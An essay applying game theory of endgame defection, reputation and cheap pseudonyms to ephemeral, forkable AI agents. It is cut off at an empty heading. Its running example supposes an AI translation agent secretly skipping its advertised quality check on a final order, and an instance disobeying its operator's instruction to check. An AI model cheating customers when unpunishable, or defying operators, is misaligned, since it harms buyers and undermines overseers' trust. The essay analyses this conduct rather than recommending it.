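# Endgame defection and reputation among short-lived and copyable AI agents

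## What endgame defection and reputation are, and what an AI agent consists of

Endgame defection is cheating in or near the last round of a series of dealings, when little or no chance remains for anyone to punish it. Reputation is a record of past conduct, attached to an identity, that others use to decide how to treat its holder. It restrains people mainly through the business they expect to do later, so it restrains them less as their dealings near an end. A fishmonger with regular customers and a good name in town has less to lose by selling bad fish if he is about to leave. The same problem now arises for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks for somebody with little supervision. Some already buy, sell and negotiate, and many exist only for the length of one task.

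Suppose an AI agent sells translations of contracts on an online marketplace. Buyers pay in advance and rate the work afterwards, and over some months the agent has earned a very good rating. Its operator will shut it down tonight after the last order. The agent can check that last translation line by line, as advertised, or skip the check and save the computing cost. Does its rating still give it a reason to check?

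The seller's reputation still brings in the buyer, who picked this seller because of it. But it may no longer hold the seller to the advertised standard, since a bad review tomorrow would go to an agent that takes no more orders. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe reputation as both a source of information and a way of imposing sanctions. On the last night, the information is as good as it was yesterday, provided the agent keeps behaving as it did, but the sanction may not work. The operator may be back in business next week under the same seller name, in which case a bad review would still hurt somebody, and much of the difficulty lies in working out who.

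### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice when making its own. In the translation case the seller cooperates by doing the checking and defects by skipping it. The buyer cooperates by paying honestly and defects by clawing the money back with a false complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard names for the four payoffs: the temptation T for a player who defects alone, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for a player who cooperates alone. With the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 the game looks like this:

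| | Buyer cooperates | Buyer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller cooperates** | 3 each (R, R) | seller 0 (S), buyer 5 (T) |
| **Seller defects** | seller 5 (T), buyer 0 (S) | 1 each (P, P) |

If the buyer cooperates, the seller gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the buyer defects, the seller gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The seller does better by defecting either way, and so does the buyer. If each acts in their own interest, both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

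In a single round, only the order of the payoffs matters (T > R > P > S). Over many rounds, their size matters too, because the players add them up. Game theorists usually require that 2R be greater than T + S (here, 6 against 5), so that two players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play it one hundred times in a row, so the first people known to have played it played a repeated version. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists.

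### Repeated play, and two kinds of punishment

In a repeated game, the players play the same game repeatedly, see what happened in earlier rounds, and care about their total payoff. How the series ends matters a great deal. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, stresses that details like this determine which sets of strategies are equilibria, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone.

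The horizon may be known, as when both players know from the start that there will be ten orders. Strictly, theorists require this to be common knowledge, meaning that each player also knows that the other knows, and so on. A known last round allows backward induction, which is solving the game from its last round to its first. The horizon may instead be indefinite, with a continuation probability, written δ, that each round is followed by another. If δ is 0.9, a series lasts ten rounds on average, but nobody can tell which round is the last until it is over. Economists often use δ to account for impatience as well, but here it means only the chance of another round.

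The translation agent fits neither description exactly. Its operator knows it will be shut down tonight. The agent has this information only if its instructions or working files mention the shutdown, and the buyer probably doesn't know. So the players may hold different beliefs about when the game ends, and the buyer, who relies on the rating, is the least likely to know that it will soon stop deterring defection.

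Direct punishment comes from the partner who was cheated. For example, a buyer who got a bad translation might take the next contract elsewhere or dispute the bill. This only works if the same two parties meet again and recognise each other, so it does little to deter cheating on a marketplace where most buyers need one contract translated and never return.

Reputation lets strangers respond to cheating in place of the partner who was cheated. Theorists call the underlying pattern indirect reciprocity. A player cooperates with someone who may never repay the favour, because others are watching and will treat the player accordingly. Hu and colleagues describe the process as a loop. People observe what an agent does and judge it, and a platform combines their judgments into a summary under the agent's name. The summary affects how credible the agent looks to the next customer, who decides whether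 to hand over a task. The task then produces new behaviour for people to judge. Their example is Uber, where a low rating may put off passengers and a rating below a certain threshold can lead the company to remove the driver.

That loop works only if the reputation attaches to whoever earned it. A driver's face, licence and bank account stay together, so the person who skimped on Monday is the one without fares on Friday. In an AI agent the corresponding parts are separate, and an operator can change one without changing the others.

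### The parts of an AI agent

Developers and researchers use the word "agent" for different things. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use it to mean roughly the underlying model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory. They call one running version that serves a particular user, with its own interaction history and tools, an "agent instance", and compare it to a running copy of a program. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* makes a similar distinction in different terms. An "agent" is a definition that a developer creates once and reuses, and a "session" is a running instance of it performing a specific task. In Anthropic's terms, our translation agent might have had a thousand sessions, and "shutting it down" could mean ending the latest session or retiring the definition.

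Hu and colleagues, following earlier work, list six components of an agent that an operator can swap independently: the weights, the code that organises the work, the memory, the prompt, the tools and the context of the current run. The list covers only software, so an analysis of reputation must also include the account that ratings attach to and the person or company that receives the profits.

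| Part | What it is | What happens to it when a task ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained numbers that produce the model's output; one set can serve millions of instances | Nothing; the task leaves no trace in them |
| Instructions | Standing text about the agent's role, aims and limits | They stay until the operator edits them |
| Tools | Programs the agent may call, with its permissions, and the code that runs it | They stay until the operator changes them |
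| External memory | Files or a database that the agent reads and writes | It stays if the operator set one up and keeps it |
| Running instance | One copy at work, with its own context and task | It stops, and may or may not resume |
| Account or key | The seller name, login or cryptographic key under which the agent deals | It stays until its holder drops it |
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | It carries on |

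So most of the agent survives the end of a task, but the running instance is lost, along with anything it had worked out and not written down. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that each session on the company's platform starts with a fresh context by default, and that any state the agent built up is gone when the session ends. A developer who wants continuity attaches a memory store, a collection of text documents that remains after the session ends and that many sessions can share.

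It can also be unclear when an instance has ended. Anthropic's *Session operations* says that a session goes idle when it finishes its work, rather than terminating, and the developer can send it more work later. Archiving a session closes it to new events but keeps its history. Deleting it destroys the record, the sandbox (the closed-off computing environment where the agent worked) and the files the session produced, but leaves the memory stores and the agent's definition. An instance that has delivered "the last order" could therefore be handling a complaint about it the next day. The operator decides whether the instance has played its last round, and may not have decided yet.

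The operator also controls what later instances remember. According to Anthropic, a developer can edit a memory store directly, delete entries, or restore an earlier version. The agent's memory of having cheated, or of having lost customers over it, therefore lasts only as long as the operator wants. The marketplace and the buyers keep the agent's reputation separately, so wiping the memory store does not change it.

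Developers who build long-lived agents have had to decide what makes one the same agent from day to day. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) presents Ada, an agent that runs on a Claude model with no memory of its own between sessions. Ada's continuity comes entirely from text that software inserts into each session: a specification with a fixed identity statement and eleven values, and retrieved memories of earlier sessions. The model's weights never change, and in principle another model could run Ada. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) goes further. It defines the persisting agent by its identity, memory and code, and treats its current account as an external binding that it can exchange while remaining the same agent.

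Users may well see their assistants that way, but a marketplace's view is nearly the reverse. It attaches the rating to a known account and usually cannot tell whether the memory and code behind that account are the ones that earned the rating.

### Ephemeral, forked and re-identified agents

Being disposable, being copyable and being anonymous are different conditions, and each creates different problems for an AI agent's reputation. Writers on this subject often group them together.

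An ephemeral agent is one whose running instance ends, usually with its task. Its name may outlast the instance. If the translation agent's operator starts a new instance under the same seller account, the new instance inherits the account's rating, good or bad.

A forked agent is one that somebody has copied together with its instructions and memory, so that two or more instances continue from the same past. Forking is an ordinary software feature. Anthropic's developer guide to sessions describes a fork as a new session that starts with a copy of the original's history and gets its own identifier, while the original stays unchanged. OpenHands' *Fork a Conversation* describes much the same operation in another toolkit, which copies the events, the agent's configuration and information about its workspace. Forking need not end any instance, but it leaves unclear which one can claim the original's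 past work. If the translation agent forks into ten, all ten remember doing the work behind the rating, and if they share an account, any one of them can damage that rating for the rest.

Copying also comes in degrees. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a copier may take just the weights, the weights and the system prompt, or the whole conversation so far. Only the last gives a fork in the full sense. Two instances that share only weights have no common history of dealings, though they may well behave alike.

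A re-identified agent is the same actor under a new name. The reason can be innocent, such as a company rebranding or moving to another platform. When the purpose is to get rid of a bad record, economists call it whitewashing. An agent can change accounts in the middle of a job without the instance stopping, keeping its memory and plans.

These conditions are easy to confuse. Hu and colleagues describe "clean-slate laundering" as discarding a damaged reputation by starting a fresh instance at almost no cost. Strictly speaking, it is the new account that sheds the record, not the new instance. How difficult or expensive it is to open one depends on the marketplace, such as whether it requires identity papers or a deposit, and hardly at all on how cheaply models run. They also describe the opposite, where the operator keeps the name but quietly replaces the model, prompt or tools behind it,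 so the account keeps a rating that a different agent earned.

### Three horizons

An agent's instance, name and principal can have different horizons, so "the last round" can mean at least three different dates. The instance's horizon lasts until that copy stops for good. The name's horizon lasts until the account closes or its holder abandons it. The principal's horizon lasts as long as the person or company expects to do business where the record might follow.

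For the translation agent, all three might end tonight if the operator is closing the account and leaving the trade. In that case, nobody would lose future orders because of a bad last job. If the operator plans to run a newer model behind the same account in the morning, the instance has only a few hours left, but the name could last for years. If the operator plans to close this account and open another, the name ends tonight but the principal carries on, and the bad review matters only if somebody connects the two accounts. The instance can also be the longest-lived of the three, as when an agent with months of memory uses a series of throwaway accounts to work for one short-term client after another.

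The relevant time horizon is that of whoever decides whether to cheat. If an operator tells the agent to skimp, a rating can threaten the operator's future, so the agent's short life does not matter. Holding that operator to account requires what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, a link from an AI's actions to a responsible human. But they argue that agents also make choices that no human ordered or foresaw. To deter those choices, they think the law needs "thick" identity, a way to identify the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty can set back those goals.

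Their illustration is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whatever happens. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing one leaves both satisfied, and only a penalty on both will work. Instances of one model might be related in either way. A bad rating that will fall on tomorrow's instance could matter to tonight's instance if it shares the same goals and acts on them, but may not matter if its goals are limited to its own task.

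An operator with a long horizon can try to make its agent act as if it had one too. The operator could instruct the translation agent to check the last order as carefully as the first, and could audit the work before shutting the instance off. The rating gives the operator a reason to do this, but the instance may still not comply.

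## Game theory: why a known last round can undo cooperation, and when it does not

Suppose the translation agent has one regular customer, and both know that exactly three contracts remain. Each contract is a round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0). By backward induction, all three contracts are at risk, even though either side could retaliate for cheating on the first two.

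### Three rounds, solved from the end

In round three, neither side has later business to protect, so the round is a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Both defect and get 1 each.

In round two, the seller can't keep the buyer friendly for round three by cooperating, because the buyer will defect then anyway. The seller will get 1 in round three whatever happens, so adding that to its possible round-two payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives totals of 6, 4, 2 and 1. Defecting still gives the seller the higher total whichever choice the buyer makes. The buyer reasons the same way, and both defect.

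In round one, both players expect 1 from each of the two later rounds. Defecting again gives the higher total, 7 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates and 3 rather than 2 if the other player defects. Each player therefore ends up with 3, when cooperating throughout would have given each of them 9. With a hundred contracts, each would get 100 instead of 300.

Game theorists call this unravelling, and it also occurs in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. If the game played in each round (the stage game) has only one equilibrium, and the players know how many rounds they will play, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is to play that stage equilibrium in every round. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. This rules out threats that nobody would carry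 out.

For the prisoner's dilemma the result is even stronger. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium of the finitely repeated game, subgame perfect or not, leads to defection in every round. If an equilibrium did include cooperation, there would be a last round in which someone cooperated. That player would gain immediately by defecting instead, and the partner could not punish this because both players were already going to defect in every later round.

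A public record does not sustain cooperation either if the last round is known. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a game in which one player can give up an amount c to provide another with a larger benefit b, and no pair meets twice. Helping can therefore benefit the helper only through reputation. They prove that if everyone knows the number of rounds, nobody helps in any round, even when everyone can see all past actions.

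### What each round requires the players to believe

The full result assumes that the number of rounds is fixed, that the stage game has a single equilibrium, and that the players have common knowledge of the horizon, the payoffs and each other's rationality. But predicting defection in the later rounds requires much weaker assumptions than predicting it in the earlier ones.

A player will defect in round three if it maximises its own payoff and knows that the round is the last, whatever it believes about its partner. To defect in round two, the seller must also expect the buyer to defect in round three whatever happens in round two, so it must believe that the buyer is a payoff maximiser. To defect in round one, the seller must expect the buyer to defect in round two whatever happens in round one, so it must believe that the buyer believes that the seller is a payoff maximiser. Each additional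 round adds another layer of belief, so a hundred rounds require ninety-nine layers.

So we can predict much more confidently that someone will cheat on the last order than that they will cheat on the first of a hundred. Most of the theory in the rest of this section explains how the backward reasoning can fail somewhere between the last round and the first, but leaves the prediction for the last round unchanged.

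"Payoff" here means whatever the player cares about. If the translation agent puts enough value on accurate work for its own sake, skipping the check does not give it the highest payoff, so it isn't playing a prisoner's dilemma.

### When nobody knows which round is last

If the game continues after each round with probability δ, players have no known last round to reason back from, so a threat to punish defection can sustain cooperation. The simplest such threat is grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until either player defects and then defecting in every later round.

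If both players use grim trigger and stick to it, each expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once and then P for as long as the game lasts:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

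| Continuation probability δ | Average number of rounds | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from defecting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

Cooperation can be sustained even when the game lasts only two rounds on average, provided neither player can tell when it will end. Below δ = 0.5, no strategy can keep both players cooperating in every round. Grim trigger holds a defector to 1 per round, and no strategy can punish more harshly, because a player who keeps defecting always gets at least that much. Above 0.5, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because if each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting is the best response at any value of δ.

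The same threshold applies when strangers punish defectors. Zhu and colleagues show that in their helping game without a last round, cooperation can survive if the discount factor, their equivalent of δ, is at least c/b. Putting their payoffs into the grim-trigger formula (T = b, R = b − c, P = 0) also gives c/b. For this result to hold, either everyone must see what each player does or the recipients must tell the others publicly. If only the two parties to a deal know what happened, nobody helps in equilibrium even though the game never ends.

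Cooperation can unravel even in an open-ended game. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, construct an infinite game in which the continuation probability starts high and gradually falls towards one half. Each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, and the victim of cheating gets −3. If cheating an honest partner yields 5, cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least (5 − 2) / 5 = 0.6. The probability eventually falls below this, which makes cooperation impossible from then on, and backward reasoning rules out earlier cooperation too. If cheating yields only 4, the threshold is 0.5, the probability stays above it, and cooperation can last. A seller whose business is visibly winding down could therefore lose its incentive to cooperate long before anyone knows when its last order will come.

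### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten published the most famous puzzle about games with a known last round in 1978. A chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. Each rival sees what happened in the earlier towns.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give the game these payoffs, where a is more than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1:

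| | Rival | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | a |
| Rival enters, chain shares the market | b | 0 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Reasoning back from the last town rules out the chain's obvious plan, which is to fight the first few rivals and scare off the rest. In the twentieth town, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will share the market, and the twentieth rival will enter. A price war in the nineteenth town can't change that, so the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters without a fight. Selten accepted this logic but still expected sensible, well-informed players to ignore it, which is why he called it a paradox.

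Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out an odd consequence of Selten's game. Even if the chain has, for whatever reason, fought every rival so far, the next rival should, according to the theory, still be certain that the chain will not fight. Past conduct does not change the forecast, because everyone already knows what the chain's interests are and that it will follow them. They trace the paradox to this common knowledge. A reputation is a belief about something uncertain, so the chain cannot have one in Selten's game, where nothing is uncertain.

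Kreps and Wilson therefore add a small uncertainty. Rivals assign some probability p to the chain being "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting in the short run. An ordinary ("weak") chain does not, but it can fight anyway and leave the rivals unsure whether it is strong.

Suppose b is one half. A rival will then enter only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. If it enters and the chain fights, later rivals raise their estimate that the chain is strong, because a strong chain was certain to fight and a weak one was not. By Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence), that estimate at least doubles. Starting from one in a thousand, it can double only about ten times before it would exceed one. So at most ten rivals will have any chance of entering, whether there are twenty towns or twenty thousand. These are the last ten, because rivals know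 that with more towns than that still to come, even a weak chain would certainly fight to protect its reputation.

Milgrom and Roberts find the same pattern in a different model, where the chain's rivals allow a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. The chain will pay more to build a reputation if it has longer to use it, and it becomes willing to share markets as the end approaches.

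### How a small doubt sustains cooperation

The chain store uses its reputation to intimidate. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) applies the same idea to a reputation for playing fair. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a small probability p that the seller can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move, and that otherwise the seller is an ordinary payoff maximiser. Both know exactly how many rounds there will be.

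The authors set mutual defection at 0 and mutual cooperation at 1. On that scale the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 2, 1, 0 and −0.5. With n rounds left, and the buyer having just cooperated, the argument goes like this:

1. If the seller now defects, it gives itself away, because a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated. It becomes common knowledge that the seller is an ordinary maximiser, the rest of the game unravels, and both get 0 from then on.
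2. The buyer can take a gamble: cooperate until the seller first defects, then defect for good. This earns n if the seller really is playing tit-for-tat, and loses at most 0.5 otherwise. So the buyer can expect at least pn − 0.5, which grows with the number of rounds left.
3. An ordinary seller can imitate tit-for-tat. Its total will then stay within 2.5 of the buyer's, so it too can count on an amount that grows with the number of rounds left. The authors' bound works out at p(n − 1) − 3.5.
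4. The seller compares its options. Defecting now gives at most 2, followed by nothing. Cooperating gives at worst −0.5 now and at least p(n − 2) − 3.5 afterwards, or p(n − 2) − 4 in total. Cooperating is certainly better when n is more than 6/p + 2.

If p is 0.1 and a hundred rounds remain, the seller gets at most 2 by defecting and at least 5.8 by cooperating. These bounds are equal when 62 rounds remain. While more than 62 remain, an ordinary seller behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, so the buyer learns nothing about which one it faces.

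The gain from one defection is fixed, while the value of a reputation depends on how many rounds remain, so the final stretch in which players might defect has the same maximum length however long the game is. The buyer may sometimes defect too, but Kreps and colleagues show that the number of rounds with any defection has a fixed upper limit. If we exclude equilibria that are worse for both players than some other equilibrium, neither player defects while more than 6/p + 3 rounds remain. When p is 0.1, this is 63 rounds, which leaves at least 937 rounds of cooperation in a game of 1,000 and 9,937 in a game of 10,000.

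These are worst-case limits, and Kreps and colleagues say that they are loose. In one of their examples, the buyer is certain that the seller plays tit-for-tat, yet the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, when one would expect it only in the last. With p at 0.01, the guarantee starts only when more than 603 rounds remain, so it does not cover a game of a hundred rounds, though cooperation may well occur there. An ordinary seller always defects in the final round, so none of this protects the buyer of the last translation.

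Whether players cooperate also depends on what they doubt about each other. A player might enjoy mutual cooperation, so that its payoffs in each round differ from the standard ones. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt in this way, both still defect throughout. If both players' payoffs are in doubt, they may cooperate until near the end, but only if each expects the other to. The possibility that a player can only play tit-for-tat has a different effect, because such a player would reward cooperation and punish defection even when this lowered its own payoff.

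More generally, Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the small uncertainty cleverly enough, and they see nothing in game theory that would guide the choice. For human players, p is mostly guesswork, because nobody can rerun a seller's last day in business. It might be less so for AI agents, because a developer can run the same model through a thousand final orders and count how often it skips the check. Agents that reliably do the work to the end would support long cooperation, while a model that cheated every time in the tests would bring back something close to the original unravelling.

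### Other ways out

In all of these models, the closing rounds can go well or badly for the players depending on how they behaved earlier. Benoît and Krishna use this to unify much of the theory. In their account, cooperation needs a large enough threat in the closing rounds. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no such threat because both players defect in its closing rounds whatever they did before.

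One remedy is to give the stage game more than one equilibrium. Suppose either player can refuse to deal, which leaves both with 0 for that round. If one refuses, the other gets nothing whatever it does, so both refusing is an equilibrium. Both cheating is also an equilibrium and gives each player 1. Over ten contracts, the players can agree to deal honestly for the first seven and accept mutual cheating for the last three, but to refuse all further deals if anyone cheats in the first seven. Cheating in round seven then gains a player 2 but loses it the 3 it would have received in the last three rounds, and cheating sooner loses more. So cooperation lasts for seven rounds even though both players know when the game ends and have no doubt about each other's motives.

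Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, prove more generally that, under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has equilibria that come close to any average payoff the players could jointly reach, provided that each gets at least what they could secure against hostile partners. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, later identified exactly when this works. Every player must end up with two different equilibrium payoffs, but only one needs to have them at the start. The others can threaten that player with the lower payoff to force moves that open up different payoffs for a second player, and so on. The plain prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this condition, because no player starts with two different equilibrium payoffs.

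The refusal example is fragile, because refusing is as good as cheating only if the other side is certain to refuse too. If there is any chance that the other side will deal, cheating is the better choice, and the threat to refuse is no longer credible.

Roy Radner's 1980 solution is to assume that players are content with nearly the best payoff. In a hundred-round game against a partner who uses grim trigger, the best reply is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round, for a total of 302. Cooperating in every round gives 300. The difference is 0.02 per round, and a player who doesn't care about such a small amount will cooperate to the end.

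If a player averages its payoff over only the remaining rounds, a one-time gain of 2 from defecting adds more per round as the end approaches. A player that ignores differences of up to 0.1 per round will start to care when about twenty rounds are left. An AI instance that handles a single order is an extreme case, because it compares 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating and has no other rounds to average the difference over.

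*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) keeps the assumptions that players strictly maximise their payoffs and know all the facts, but limits how complex their strategies can be. The standard measure of complexity is the size of a finite automaton, a simple machine that has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them according to what the other player does. Tit-for-tat needs two states, while cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the hundredth needs a hundred, because the machine has to count the rounds. A machine with fewer states can't tell when it has reached the last round, so it can't wait until then to defect.

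*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to machines with far more states than the game has rounds, as long as the size of at least one machine grows more slowly than exponentially with the game's length. These equilibria can require the players to follow complicated sequences of moves, which use up the states they would need to count the rounds.

This is unlikely to restrain an AI agent that has a clock, or whose instructions include "order 97 of 100", because the agent doesn't need to do the counting itself. The result is more relevant to an agent that must track its own history and has been given no end date.

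In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Neyman shows that even a tiny departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium. The translation agent and its customers are far from having common knowledge of tonight's shutdown. This uncertainty supports cooperation on the earlier orders more than on the last one, since an agent that knows it is filling its last order can still exploit a buyer who doesn't.

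### When others see conduct imperfectly

So far each player has seen exactly what the other did. The buyer of a translation usually sees only the result, and a bad sentence may come from a skipped check or an honest mistake.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a long-lived player whose partners see only noisy signs of its behaviour and, as before, think it might be a committed type. Suppose it is really an ordinary player, and would not keep up the committed behaviour if everyone knew that. Then, under fairly general conditions, the partners' belief in its commitment eventually falls to zero, though the reputation can be valuable for a long time.

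A good reputation makes cheating safer. If buyers are nearly sure that a seller always checks its work, they will blame one bad translation on bad luck, so the seller can skip a check now and then with little harm to its reputation. But a seller that skips checks produces slightly more bad translations than one that never does. Over enough orders, the difference shows up in the record, and buyers learn that the seller skips checks. In Kreps and Wilson's model, however, a single lapse destroys the reputation at once, so the chain store avoids any lapse until near the end. Kreps and Wilson remark that reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is.

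The result concerns the very long run, and a seller with two hundred orders may retire well before buyers have learned enough for it to apply. It also assumes that the seller stays the same. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* drops that assumption and lets a new player occasionally take over unnoticed. Partners can then never be quite sure who they are dealing with, and the incentive to maintain a reputation can last indefinitely. An operator who may quietly replace the model behind an account creates this sort of uncertainty, which makes old ratings less informative but also gives the current agent a reason to show that it is trustworthy.

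### Does backward induction follow from rationality?

Some theorists object to backward induction itself. Rosenthal argued in 1981 that a player should treat a game like the chain store's as an ordinary decision problem, assigning a subjective probability to each later move and working back from there. A store manager who thinks an early price war has a good chance of scaring off rivals should then start one, whatever the equilibrium is. Kreps and Wilson reply that such probabilities are ad hoc, but admit that their own assumptions about what the rivals know are too.

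Robert Aumann gave the main defence of backward induction in 1995. He proved that if players have common knowledge of rationality, they will reach the backward-induction outcome in games where they move one at a time and can see every earlier move, such as the chain-store game. Rationality here means that a player would not choose an option it knew to be worse for itself than another, even at points in the game that play never reaches.

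Ken Binmore and Philip Reny question what this argument assumes players would believe after an unexpected move. Suppose the first rival enters and the chain starts a price war, which a rational chain would never do according to the argument. The second rival might conclude that the chain is irrational, that it made a mistake, or that it is rational but has doubts about the rivals. Under some of these explanations, the second rival should stay out. But if a price war could have that effect, a rational chain might have reason to start one, and the original argument fails. Reny showed that in many games of this type, common belief in rationality cannot hold at every point the players could reach. Binmore argued that nobody can say what is rational in such a game without first saying what players would conclude from a surprising move.

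The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Aumann proved what follows from common knowledge of rationality, but did not claim that real players have it. Binmore and Reny doubt that this is a sensible assumption about players who might see evidence against it. Aumann's theorem does not cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because players in that game move simultaneously. The short proof that every equilibrium of the game leads to defection does not depend on how players respond to surprises. But an equilibrium assumes that each player correctly predicts the other's strategy, and a buyer who has just seen the seller cooperate when the equilibrium called for defection may reasonably stop trusting that prediction.

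The objection seems right to me for long games, where the argument relies on dozens of layers of belief that one surprising act of cooperation can undermine.

On either account, a payoff-maximising seller that knows it has reached its last order will skip the check. The accounts differ only in how much earlier the cheating starts.

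## Economic models: what happens when a bad name can be dropped

Grim trigger and similar strategies depend on other players recognising a cheater when they meet it again. If the translation agent's operator can open a new seller account for free, it can abandon the old one and escape the punishment.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation a community can keep up when members can drop a bad name. In one of their examples from the early web, members of an online support group for people with eating disorders caught a woman inventing her story. They drove her out, and she reappeared in other support groups with new stories.

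### Why newcomers have to pay

In their model, a large number of players meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and its victim loses 1. After each round a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of new players arrives, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Nobody knows in advance when they will leave. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is behind it. Between rounds, a player can take a new name for free and then looks exactly like a real newcomer.

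With fixed names, a mild rule is enough to make everyone cooperate, as long as players stay for at least two rounds on average. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and defect for one round against anyone who broke it. With free names the rule fails, because a player can defect, gain 1, and return under a new name, and everyone will cooperate with them as a newcomer.

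The community could punish collectively, with everyone defecting forever once anyone has defected. In theory, this supports full cooperation even when new names are free. But Friedman and Resnick assume that players occasionally make mistakes, or that a few enjoy causing trouble, and in either case a single defection ends cooperation permanently. Shorter collective punishments fail too, because in a large population somebody defects in almost every round.

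A more robust solution is to make a new name worth less than an old one with a good record. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Veterans in good standing cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with some probability q. A cheater who returns under a new name faces these defections again.

We can work out how large q must be, leaving mistakes aside and assuming a large population. Cheating gains a veteran 1 now. With probability 1 − α it is still there in the next round, as a newcomer. If it then meets a veteran who takes dues, it gets −1 when it could have had 1, a loss of 2. If it meets another newcomer, which happens with probability α, it loses the extra 1 that it could have taken as a veteran. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

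(1 − α) · q · [2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1, which gives q ≥ 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and veterans must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. Each time, the veteran gets 1 more and the newcomer 2 less than if both had cooperated, so the pair is worse off by 1. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. Over an average stay, each player loses about half the payoff from one round of cooperation.

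This loss is small, but it falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong, and the paper's main theorem is that the community can't avoid it. No equilibrium does substantially better than dues if α is below 0.3, mistakes are rare, and the population is large enough for mistakes to happen regularly.

The proof uses two observations. First, veterans must on average do better than newcomers by enough to stop people from cheating and starting again. In a large population somebody cheats in almost every round, so the fairer rule of taking dues only after a round with cheating would still take them almost every time. Adjusting the dues to the number of cheats in the previous round would deter nobody, because one more cheat would hardly change that number. Second, the most efficient way to create the gap is for veterans to take something from newcomers, since the veterans get part of what the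 newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on small, low-value deals is less efficient in this model because nobody receives the lost value.

Dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention that new eBay sellers have to accept lower prices, and that when people trade cards for the game *Magic*, the person without a reputation has to mail their card first. A new translation account might have to work at a discount or deliver before the buyer pays.

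But dues deter only a player who may come back. Friedman and Resnick exclude the endgame by assuming that players can't foresee their own exit, and acknowledge that players who choose when to leave may defect beforehand. They cite work by Steven Tadelis in which a player can privately sell its name when it leaves, which gives it a reason to protect the name's reputation until then.

Dues deter cheating only if players stay longer than they would need to with fixed names. If players stayed for fewer than about 2.6 rounds on average, q would have to exceed 1 in the formula above. This means the threat of one round as a newcomer would not deter cheating even if every veteran defected against every newcomer.

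### Entry fees, and names that nobody can replace

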